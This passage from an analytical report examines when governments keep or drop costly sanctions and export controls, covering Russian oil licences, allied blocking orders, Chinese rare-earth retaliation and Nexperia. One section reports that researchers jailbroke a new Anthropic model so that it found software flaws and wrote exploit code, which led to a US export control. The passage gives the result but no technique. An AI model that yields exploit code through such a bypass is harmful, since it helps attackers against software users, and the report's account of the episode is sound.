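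Wright defended the deal in early December, after the last tanker had turned away. According to RMF24's *Tankowce zawróciły, ale USA bronią umowy z Rosją*, he said that diesel had fallen by a dollar a gallon since its September peak and that the Russian fuel's destination did not matter because the market is global. A barrel sold in Brazil can ease prices in New York, but Wright also called Russian diesel a small part of the administration's effort, so it is hard to credit the deal with much of the fall.

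### How much did Russia earn?

In the best-known estimate, the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air found that Russia earned an extra 6 billion euros ($6.9 billion) in the first two weeks of fighting. That figure reflects the effect of the war rather than the licences, since nearly all of the period came before the licence of 12 March. In April the International Monetary Fund raised its forecast of Russian growth in 2026 by 0.3 percentage points to 1.1 percent, also citing higher oil and gas prices as the main reason.

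Russia would have received much of this money even without American permission. The extra revenue from the licences depends on how many more barrels Russia sold and how much less of a discount it had to offer. A discount $10 a barrel smaller would be worth $1 billion on every 100 million barrels. Bessent said that the extra revenue was very small, while Vladyslav Vlasiuk, an adviser to Zelensky, told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that even temporary waivers could bring Moscow billions. Figures for the discount would have largely settled the disagreement, but neither gave any.

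Vlasiuk also argued that there was too little Russian oil to make up for the closed strait. This is compatible with his other claim, because a few billion dollars is a lot of money for Russia's war effort, while the oil sold to earn it may be a small fraction of what the world was missing. This also weakens the case for the licences, because they gave buyers little relief compared with what Russia gained.

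### What a refusal to renew was worth

Critics worried about the precedent as well as the money. Zelensky said that lifting sanctions on an aggressor would damage the world's reputation, and three leading Democratic senators condemned the April renewal as a "180-degree reversal". Brett Erickson, a sanctions consultant, thought that energy shortages were leaving Washington with few options and that relying on Moscow would badly damage the sanctions system. Matthew Murray, a former Commerce Department official, was more open to using selective relief to try to influence Russia, but the administration publicly demanded nothing from Moscow in return for the spring licences.

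The licences for crude at sea were temporary, but a measure announced for 30 days was in force for 89 of the 97 days between 12 March and 17 June. In April OFAC also weakened the promise that the measure would cover only stranded oil, by moving the loading deadline from 12 March to 17 April, which legalised five more weeks of cargoes. An exporter that expects the deadline to move again has an incentive to keep filling tankers. The May licence was stricter on this point, because it kept the April deadline and so applied to a shrinking stock of oil.

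Bessent's promises on Russian and Iranian oil can be compared unusually closely because he made both at the same briefing on 15 April, with oil at the same price. The promise on Russian oil lasted two days, while the one on Iranian oil held for more than two months, until Iran offered something in return. This is probably because the United States was at war with Iran and so valued the sanctions on Iranian oil more, and because the importers that lobbied Washington mostly wanted Russian cargoes.

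Observers soon learned to discount such statements. When the second Russian licence lapsed on 16 May, Bloomberg reported that pressure from Asian allies and a tight market could lead to another, and OFAC issued one two days later. But the price of oil was not a reliable guide to renewals either. OFAC renewed the licence in April with Brent below $90, then let it lapse in May with oil near $100. An Indian refiner planning its purchases would have learned more from its own government's talks in Washington than from the market or the Treasury secretary's statements.

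## What happens when the costs fall on allies?

The Asian governments that lobbied Washington for Russian oil in 2026 were bearing losses from sanctions they had not chosen. Allied voters can't punish the sender's leaders, so a sender can ignore allies' losses more easily than those of its own exporters. But allies can sell the target what the sender withholds, and they can order companies on their territory not to comply with the sanctions.

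In the worked example, the sender keeps the control at any market cost up to 15. If allied suppliers replace half of what the sender withholds, the security benefit falls from 10 to perhaps 5, and the highest cost the sender will accept falls to 10. The sender will then drop a control that costs it 12, although that cost has not changed. When allied governments order their companies to disobey the control, the sender must either punish companies from friendly countries or let everyone see that those companies can ignore it.

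### Why coalitions break up

Statistical studies had found that sanctions worked no better, and sometimes worse, when more countries joined them, even though broader sanctions should hurt the target more. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, tested several explanations on cases that began between 1914 and 1990, including two about bargaining. One was that senders might seek partners mainly in disputes where the target is least willing to give in. The other was that a coalition might unite only around a demand too rigid to allow compromise. Drezner found no support for either. Senders cooperated no more often in territorial disputes or disputes between hostile states, and their cooperation did not make sanctions last significantly longer.

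The evidence pointed to weak enforcement instead. Coalitions without the backing of an international organisation won fewer concessions than senders acting alone, and they did worse as cooperation increased. Coalitions with that backing won more concessions as cooperation increased. Drezner's estimates imply that, at the highest level of cooperation, the shortfall for a coalition without backing, compared with a lone sender, is almost four times the gain for a coalition with it.

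Drezner blames failures of enforcement mainly on governments changing their minds rather than on companies smuggling. The informal coalitions with the most cooperation cost the target 3.3 percent of its national product on average, compared with 1 percent for senders acting alone. If smuggling were the main problem, these coalitions would have done little damage. Despite its losses, the target had reason to wait for the coalition to collapse.

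During the 1980 grain embargo against the Soviet Union, Argentina abandoned the other exporters' pledge of restraint after the Soviets offered it 25 percent more than the market price. Australia and then Canada later increased their sales. Each departure gave the remaining countries less reason to hold back, until the United States bore most of the burden of a policy that had largely stopped working.

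An international organisation can slow this process by compensating wavering members and by reassuring each government that the others are still enforcing the measures. It also gives leaders an argument against their own exporters. The sender's other option is to threaten to punish allies who leave, but this threat is time-inconsistent because the sender may not want a second dispute once an ally has left.

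These results come from a small sample, since only 25 of the 110 cases in the main analysis had more than minor cooperation. International organisations may also back sanctions that their members would have enforced anyway. Drezner measured success by the target's concessions, which are not the aim of a denial control. The findings are compatible with Martin's argument that costly measures attract partners, because she studied whether countries join and Drezner studied whether coalitions hold.

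Some allies never stop trading with the target. Bryan Early, whose research *Sanctions Enforcement* quotes, argues that allies cooperate with the United States when it costs them little, and use the alliance as cover when they can profit from trade with the target. Early finds that democratic allies with large, commercially competitive economies, such as Britain, Canada and Japan, are the most likely to undercut American sanctions through trade. These are also the countries whose help matters most. Rivals such as the Soviet Union more often gave targets aid, which did less lasting harm to the sanctions than trade did.

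Washington seldom finds it worthwhile to force any one ally to comply, because each country adds only a little to the pressure on the target, while a quarrel with it can do a lot of harm. This reasoning is weaker for technology that only two or three countries can make, because a single ally's cooperation can decide whether a control works. That is why Washington worked so hard to get the Netherlands and Japan to join its controls on chip-making tools.

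### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

In the early 1980s, European companies were helping the Soviet Union build a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European governments wanted an alternative to Middle Eastern oil, and their engineering firms needed orders during a recession. The Reagan administration feared that the pipeline would earn Moscow hard currency and leave Europe dependent on Soviet gas.

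Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981. President Reagan held Moscow responsible and stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The American manufacturer Caterpillar lost a large order for pipe-laying machines to its Japanese rival, Komatsu. European firms could still build the turbines that would push gas along the Soviet pipeline, although many of these firms relied on General Electric designs or parts.

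On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. It now covered equipment made in European factories, including equipment for contracts the companies had already signed.

European governments answered with orders of their own. On 2 August Britain used a 1980 law against foreign interference in its trade to forbid four companies to comply with the American ban. One of them, John Brown, was building turbines in Scotland. Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally in Europe, told Parliament that it was wrong for one powerful country to stop others from fulfilling existing contracts. On 23 August France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver the compressors it had promised. In September a Dutch court ordered another American-owned company to deliver its goods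 because the American ban had no force in the Netherlands.

Dresser France could not obey both governments. It shipped its first compressors on 26 August, and the US Commerce Department cut it off from American goods and technology the same day. Washington took similar action against British, Italian and West German companies over the following weeks, but soon narrowed the penalties to oil and gas equipment.

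The administration's position was awkward because Reagan had lifted the grain embargo the year before, and in July 1982 he offered Moscow another year of grain sales. American officials argued that buying grain used up Soviet hard currency, whereas the pipeline would earn more of it. The difference was real, but it was hard to persuade Europeans to give up their Soviet orders while American farmers were still selling grain to Moscow.

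On 13 November, 148 days after extending the ban, Reagan lifted it, along with the original restrictions on American oil and gas equipment. He said the allies had agreed to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied other sources of energy, to strengthen controls on strategic technology and to coordinate their lending to Moscow. France immediately denied being party to any such agreement. The Polish authorities had just announced the release of Lech Wałęsa, the leader of the Solidarity trade union, but martial law was still in force and the union remained illegal.

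The target had therefore not met the American demand, and the allies had not promised to give up the pipeline, which was delivering gas to France by early 1984. The United States had retreated, though only partly for economic reasons. American companies' lost sales were small compared with the damage to the alliance, at a time when Washington needed European governments to accept new American nuclear missiles in their countries.

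### The laws of 1996

In 1996 Congress again tried to control foreign companies, passing two laws that Drezner cites as examples of pressure on allies to cooperate. The Helms-Burton Act, passed after Cuba shot down two small planes flown by an exile group, created a right to sue over property seized in Cuba. The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act required penalties for foreign companies that invested more than $40 million a year in either country's oil and gas industry.

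In November 1996 the European Union adopted a blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws and lets them recover damages in European courts. The EU also challenged Helms-Burton at the World Trade Organization. Losing the case would have embarrassed the United States, and winning it on national-security grounds could have encouraged other countries to use the same excuse for their own trade barriers.

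Both laws gave the president a way to avoid enforcing them. President Bill Clinton suspended the right to sue before anyone could use it, and in April 1997 the EU paused its trade case while the two sides negotiated.

In September 1997 the French oil company Total and its Russian and Malaysian partners signed a $2 billion contract to develop an Iranian gas field. In May 1998 the Clinton administration found that the investment broke the US sanctions law on Iran, but it waived the penalties, citing the national interest, and indicated that it would treat similar European investments the same way. In return, the EU promised closer cooperation against terrorism and the spread of weapons technology.

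Washington thus obtained something for its waivers, but the companies the law was meant to deter could keep their investments. No president imposed penalties under the Iran law until 2010. Drezner nevertheless credits it with helping to deny Iran significant foreign capital. Total's contract makes that claim look too strong, although smaller companies without a government to negotiate for them may well have stayed away.

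A blocking order works only if companies fear their own government more than they fear losing the American market. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the EU updated its blocking statute to protect companies that stayed in Iran, but Total left anyway. A large company with American lenders and shareholders had far more to lose in the United States than in Iran. In 1982, by contrast, European companies had firm orders to fill, and their governments were ready to compel them to deliver. Allied defiance may therefore threaten American financial sanctions less than it threatened the pipeline ban.

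### Korean chip factories in China

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix produce a large share of their memory chips in China, using American equipment. Washington initially exempted them from its October 2022 controls for a year. In October 2023 BIS made the exemption open-ended by naming their factories "validated end-users", which let them receive approved American equipment without a licence for each shipment.

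On 29 August 2025, four days after South Korea's president visited the White House, BIS announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. Officials described the exemption as a loophole that put American competitors at a disadvantage. They said they intended to license what the factories needed to keep operating but not to let them expand or upgrade their technology. BIS expected the change to bring about 1,000 extra licence applications a year, and South Korea pressed for something simpler. In late December Washington approved annual licences for both companies, covering equipment for 2026.

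This was a smaller retreat than it may seem, because BIS had said from the start that the factories could keep running. The annual licences mainly spared the companies the paperwork and delay of applying for each shipment, but did not restore the earlier promise. Chip-making equipment lasts for many years, so a company deciding whether to buy it needs to know what Washington will allow beyond the next twelve months.

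The threat behind the annual licence is also more credible in some forms than in others. If Washington refused to renew the licence, the factories would gradually run short of parts and buyers everywhere would pay more for memory chips. The AI boom had already made these chips scarce, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Samsung and SK Hynix can therefore reasonably doubt that Washington would refuse renewal. A threat to block upgrades is easier to believe, because the factories would fall behind slowly and no sudden shortage would force officials to reconsider.

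### The June 2026 control on AI models

In June 2026 the US government used an export control to cut off an AI service that people in allied countries were already using. The American company Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work such as finding flaws in software.

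Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reported the finding to the administration, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser,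 2026) calls the order the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it.

#### How allies reacted

The G7 leaders met in France three days later. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron warned that America's leading AI companies would suffer if Washington could cut off access overnight, InfoCom's *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026) reports. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, argued that democracies needed access to such models to protect critical infrastructure.

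Modi's point applied to work already under way. Before the order, Anthropic had given organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos so they could look for weaknesses in their computer systems. Some were in health care, power and water, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The order was intended to prevent cyberattacks, but it also took a defensive tool away from friendly countries.

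European leaders mostly asked for access and avoided a confrontation. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the summit that it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models safely, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Several delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. But the leaders' lunch with AI executives produced no binding outcome, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

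Allies had fewer options than in 1982, when the French government could order Dresser France to ship compressors that were already in France. It could not make Anthropic serve French customers from computers in the United States, and no allied company had an equally capable model to offer instead. Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, was seeking funds at a valuation about one-fortieth of Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

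#### Why Washington lifted the control

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and that the permission extended to their foreign employees. Allied governments and companies were not on the list. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos was still available only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic talked to the government about access for its other domestic and foreign partners.

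In his letter withdrawing the controls, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had also trained a new safety filter, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests from ordinary users.

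These were real concessions, but their effect on security is less certain. Anthropic found that all the other models it tested, including older and weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the original danger was small and fixing it removed little risk. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but government researchers who tested the safeguards before and after the change agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Some of the undertakings also extended work Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

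The government's original aim is also unclear. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman lists two explanations for the order besides the jailbreak. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. If the order was partly meant to make Anthropic more cooperative, it resembled a coercive sanction on an American company, and Washington lifted it when the company complied. Anthropic also had reason to settle because it was preparing to go public, and investors would not welcome the risk of another shutdown.

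The case that market costs drove the reversal rests mainly on timing. The government dropped a national-security measure after 18 days, during which American customers, foreign customers and allied leaders all had reason to complain. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Lutnick's public explanation also mentioned strengthening American leadership in AI, which is hard to do while the country's best models are unavailable. But no official said that the disruption was the reason. If allied complaints had been decisive, Washington would probably have included some allies in the first easing, nine days after the summit ended. The security undertakings are the better-supported explanation, though the disruption probably hurried both sides.

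#### The lasting cost

IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) argued at the time that the immediate loss to European businesses was limited, because the models were only three days old and probably no company had built its business around them yet. The larger cost may come from customers' fear that it could happen again. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, expects European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers and sees Chinese companies as the main alternative.

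Competitors saw an opportunity. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model for customers to download and run on their own computers, and advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that a Japanese company, Sakana, promised advanced capability "without the risk of export controls". Neither company could have developed its model in a few days, so the order changed their advertising more than their products. Before 12 June, Canada had also announced its plan for alternatives to the big AI companies. The order strengthened an existing movement towards independence, but nobody has measured how many customers switched.

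Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries without leading AI companies negotiate guarantees of access. They note that allied users lost the models without warning and had no contractual remedy. American farm groups won similar protection for grain contracts after the 1980 embargo, though with an exception for national emergencies. An access guarantee would probably need a similar exception, since no American president is likely to give up the power to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. The guarantee's value to allies would depend on who decides when the exception applies.

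## What happens when the target can retaliate?

A target that dominates the supply of something the sender needs can deliberately raise the sender's market costs. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earth metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric motors and missiles. In 2025, it also made 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, according to US estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

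Retaliation is meant to change the sanctioning government's policy, unlike an unrelated price shock. When a Brazilian court partly closed the Alunorte refinery in 2018, it made the sanctions on Rusal more expensive, but it was not trying to influence American policy, and the refinery would have stayed shut whatever Washington did. A government can wait for such a shock to pass, but retaliation lasts as long as the target wants it to, and the quickest way to end it is usually to meet the target's demands.

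In the worked example, a far-sighted sender could keep its control through a bad year because better years would follow. Suppose instead that the target adds 12 to the ordinary market cost of 4 for as long as the control is in force. The sender then loses 6 each year it keeps the control, or 18 over three years, compared with a single loss of 5 if it drops it. Looking ahead therefore gives the sender more reason to drop the control, unless it expects the target to stop retaliating first or its own firms to find other suppliers. It might also keep the control because it fears that dropping it would invite retaliation against all its later controls.

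Retaliation is expensive for the target too. Its exporters lose sales, and customers who have been cut off once will pay for alternatives, which weakens the target's next threat. China has often reduced this problem by requiring export licences instead of banning exports. Its officials can approve enough shipments to keep customers buying and delay enough to hurt them, without announcing a new policy.

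### ZTE, 2018

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies for seven years from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. ZTE had pleaded guilty the year before to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran, and had promised to discipline the employees responsible. The department found that ZTE had paid them full bonuses and lied about it.

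ZTE could not make its products without American chips, and within about three weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. Its suppliers also suffered. Acacia Communications, an American company that had earned 30 percent of its 2017 revenue from ZTE, lost about a third of its market value in a day.

On 13 May President Trump wrote that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business because China was losing too many jobs. The next day he noted that ZTE bought many parts from American companies and linked the case to trade talks with Beijing. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept for ten years a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department. If it broke these terms, the department could impose a new ten-year ban. The department lifted the existing ban on 13 July.

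Washington obtained exceptionally harsh terms, but it gave up a seven-year ban on a repeat offender after three months, following an appeal from the offender's government. The Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but negotiators from the two chambers removed that provision. If Washington hoped for favours elsewhere, it was disappointed in at least one case. The American chip maker Qualcomm abandoned its purchase of the Dutch company NXP that July after failing to get Chinese approval.

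China had leverage in 2018 because its market was large and Trump wanted a trade deal, so it did not need to cut off supplies of a vital material.

### Rare earths and chip-design software, spring 2025

In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China imposed export controls on seven rare earths (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Exporters needed licences to ship these metals and magnets made from them. In May, China exported about a quarter as many rare-earth magnets as a year earlier. Ford stopped making its Explorer in Chicago for a week, Suzuki halted production of its Swift in Japan, and several European parts makers shut production lines. The European suppliers' association said in early June that China had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of licence applications made since April.

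The magnets account for a tiny part of a car's cost, but a factory cannot finish the car without them. The losses therefore far exceeded the value of the missing magnets, and China could cause those losses while giving up little export revenue.

In May Washington and Beijing agreed to a truce in Geneva, but Washington soon accused Beijing of withholding the licences it had promised. Late that month the Commerce Department told the three leading suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licences to sell to China. The three had more than 70 percent of the Chinese market, and Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts.

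After talks in London in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had introduced several measures because rare earths were not arriving, and that it would remove them as supplies resumed. On 2 July the department lifted the software restrictions, about five weeks after imposing them. Washington had used the restrictions as leverage, apparently with success, but it obtained only a promise of licences for goods that American companies had been able to buy without licences in March. Chinese chip designers had also learned that they could suddenly lose access to the software they relied on.

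### The Affiliates Rule

BIS's Entity List used to cover a listed company but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new firm to buy American goods, which BIS then had to find and list by name. BIS said in its Federal Register notice (2025) that this made evasion easy and took up a great deal of its time.

The Affiliates Rule, in force from 29 September 2025, closed this gap with the ownership test that OFAC already used. It automatically restricted any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. Indirect stakes counted, and stakes were added together, so a company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another was restricted, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. Exporters had to work out who owned their customers, and they were liable even for honest mistakes. According to WireScreen, a company that sells ownership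 data, the list named only about 1,300 China-related parties, and the rule would add more than 20,000 subsidiaries.

#### China's response

On 9 October, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China announced much broader controls. Companies anywhere in the world would need Beijing's permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. The requirement also covered products made with Chinese rare-earth technology, and China would refuse permission for military users, as Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* reports. Beijing also adopted its own 50 percent test for subsidiaries of companies on its blacklists. Officials could hardly have written such detailed controls in ten days, so the Affiliates Rule probably influenced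 their timing more than their contents.

Trump threatened China with a 100 percent tariff and a ban on sales of critical software. On 30 October he and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, cut its tariffs on China by 10 percentage points and suspend measures against Chinese shipping. China would suspend the October controls and its retaliatory tariffs, and buy American soybeans. China also paused its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

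The suspension began on 10 November, after the rule had been in force for 42 days. The 0.1 percent requirement was not due to start until December, so Washington acted largely because of damage it expected. That expectation was reasonable after the factory closures in the spring.

#### A suspension with a return date

The law firm ArentFox Schiff noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the suspension in a television interview before BIS had published anything. In its Federal Register notice (2025), BIS did not mention China or explain why the danger of evasion had become tolerable. It estimated that the suspension would spare exporters 245 licence applications in a year, a small number beside 20,000 subsidiaries. Perhaps few of the subsidiaries bought goods that needed a licence, or perhaps BIS expected exporters to drop these customers rather than apply for licences.

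Under the notice, the rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026. But in September, Bessent announced that the two countries had extended the truce by two months, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, again without giving a substantive reason. China extended its pause on the October controls to the same day, Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reported. Its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban now runs to 27 January. In early December the Affiliates Rule was still suspended, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in the middle of the month.

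Because both sides' restrictions return automatically, either government can escalate by doing nothing. The Straits Times observed that China could have retaliated in November by letting the gallium pause expire. The automatic return makes both sides' threats easier to carry out. It also makes a breakdown in the talks more dangerous for companies that have assumed another extension.

The two governments also disagree about whether China has kept its side of the bargain. The White House said that China's new general licences would in effect remove the controls imposed since 2023. But the licensing system of April 2025 stayed in force, and VOA reports that China still forbids exports of the minerals to American military users. In November 2026 American negotiators were still urging China to deliver the rare earths it had promised, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths,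 agriculture commitments* (2026). When slow licensing causes a shortage, the cause is hard to prove because no published rule has changed.

China's leverage has not prevented every new American control. In November 2026 Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced AI chips. Beijing said this violated the truce, but extended the gallium pause a few days later. Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University, told Bloomberg that China retained a "re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure went further. Beijing may also have been waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the new rules, and Xi has reason to want calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

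### Nexperia, autumn 2025

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule would also cover Nexperia. American officials had told the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), Nexperia promised the Dutch government that it would change how it was run, but did not.

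On 30 September, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a previously unused 1952 law that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites serious governance failings that put Europe at risk of losing important technology. In a separate case brought by some of the company's managers, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and placed nearly all the shares with a trustee.

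China then stopped Nexperia's Chinese sites from exporting. Jacobs, in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*, dates the ban to 4 October, before the Dutch government made its order public, while Taylor Wessing gives 14 October. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025) reported that carmakers warned they were running out of chips and that Honda had to close a factory in Mexico.

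China promised at Busan to let the exports resume, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) presents the suspension as a constructive response to Chinese goodwill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands suspends Nexperia takeover order as China eases export curbs*, Karremans also said the company showed no sign of repeating the conduct that had worried him. Taylor Wessing thinks pressure from carmakers may have played a part. The three explanations are compatible, though the timing suggests the order would have lasted longer if chip exports had continued.

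Karremans could not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech, because the court had removed it and the government refused to interfere with the court. Reuters' *China warns of global chip shortages as Nexperia dispute escalates again* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Nexperia's Chinese unit was still demanding that the Dutch side restore Wingtech's control, and Beijing was accusing the Dutch government of doing too little to end the proceedings. The court's decision withstood the retaliation better than the minister's order did, probably because no politician could withdraw it in exchange for concessions.

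That firmness was expensive. The Dutch headquarters stopped supplying wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, to the Dongguan plant. According to Wingtech's chairwoman, the headquarters was spending about $300 million to move 90 percent of its capacity outside China by mid-2026 (The Business Times, *Europe and China's feud over chips is reaching a breaking point*). By September 2026 the Chinese side had found other wafers and was rebuilding its own supply chain. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that the Dutch company is now seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants.

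### Forced retreats or bargaining counters?

A government that imposes a control as a bargaining chip should be willing to say what would end it, and should gain something it lacked before the dispute. If it instead retreats under pressure, it mostly gets back what the target took away in retaliation, while its original reasons for the control still apply.

The software restrictions fit the first description fairly well, since Lutnick said while they were in force what would get them lifted. The Affiliates Rule fits the second better. BIS justified it solely by the need to stop evasion, argued that national security required this rule "or a stricter rule", and invited comments on whether the 50 percent threshold was too high. Listed companies could set up subsidiaries just as easily in November as in September. China's main concession was to suspend controls it had announced after the rule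 took effect.

The Affiliates Rule was arguably a successful bargaining counter because Washington gained more than an end to China's retaliation against it. China also made concessions on its gallium ban, which was ten months old when the dispute began, and on soybean purchases, which had nothing to do with the rule. But the United States also gave up tariffs and shipping measures at Busan, so nobody can tell which concession was made in return for which. The rule may have become a bargaining counter since then. The National Law Review expects its return to depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy.

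ZTE is a mixed case. The company paid heavily for relief, but Trump himself linked Beijing and the trade talks to the decision to offer it.

For a denial control, the practical result is similar under either reading, because the restricted companies can buy again. A successful trade may do more harm in the long run, because the target learns to collect controls of its own. On 30 November 2026 China announced that exporters of certain advanced humanoid robots would need licences from 29 December. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University analyst, told Bloomberg that China was systematically identifying and controlling technologies in which its firms play a key role, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns*. Chinese companies made 97 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026. Few factories rely on such robots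 yet, so withholding them would hurt far less than withholding magnets.

### Reducing the exposure

In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years and promised to find buyers for all the magnets from a new factory, due to open in 2028. Without the price guarantee, Chinese producers could drive a new competitor out of business by selling more cheaply. The United States has also signed minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia, Thailand and Australia. From January 2027, American defence contractors may no longer use Chinese magnets in most military equipment, which should give other producers some guaranteed customers.

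Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) calls this overly optimistic because China has 91 percent of refining and 94 percent of magnet production, and expects Chinese dominance to last until at least 2030. For gallium and similar minerals, Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* judged in November 2025 that meaningful Western output was probably years away. Japan's experience also suggests a long wait. Japan began financing other suppliers after China cut off its supply of rare earths in 2010, but more than a decade later it still bought about 60 percent of them from China, down from about 90 percent.

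Stockpiles can help much sooner, because a sender can withstand retaliation without replacing the target's supply. In the worked example, a stockpile that reduced the damage from 12 to 10 would keep the sender's costs in an ordinary year below the threshold of 15, so the control would survive at least until the stockpile ran out. The truce has given companies time to build stockpiles, which they can do if China issues enough licences.

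China may be trying to stop its customers from switching to other suppliers. On 30 November 2026 several American agencies warned companies about a series of new Chinese decrees. According to Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026), one decree could penalise companies that try to depend less on Chinese suppliers, and another threatens those that look for critical minerals elsewhere. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reported that China's commerce ministry replied that its laws were defensive and that companies operating legally had nothing to fear. The American warning gives examples of enforcement only for a different decree, which Beijing used in May and August to forbid cooperation with European Union investigations. If China enforces the supply-chain rules, a manufacturer that signs a contract with a new magnet supplier could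 lose its Chinese supply years before the new supplier is ready.

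## Which costly controls lasted, and why?

Governments have kept some restrictions for years despite high prices, lost sales or threats of retaliation. Examples include the American campaign against Iranian oil from 2012, the price cap on Russian oil, Europe's cut in Russian gas, the American restrictions on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and the Dutch refusal to sell China the most advanced chip-making machines. Some of these cost the countries that imposed them much less than they seem to have.

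### Iranian oil, 2012 to 2015

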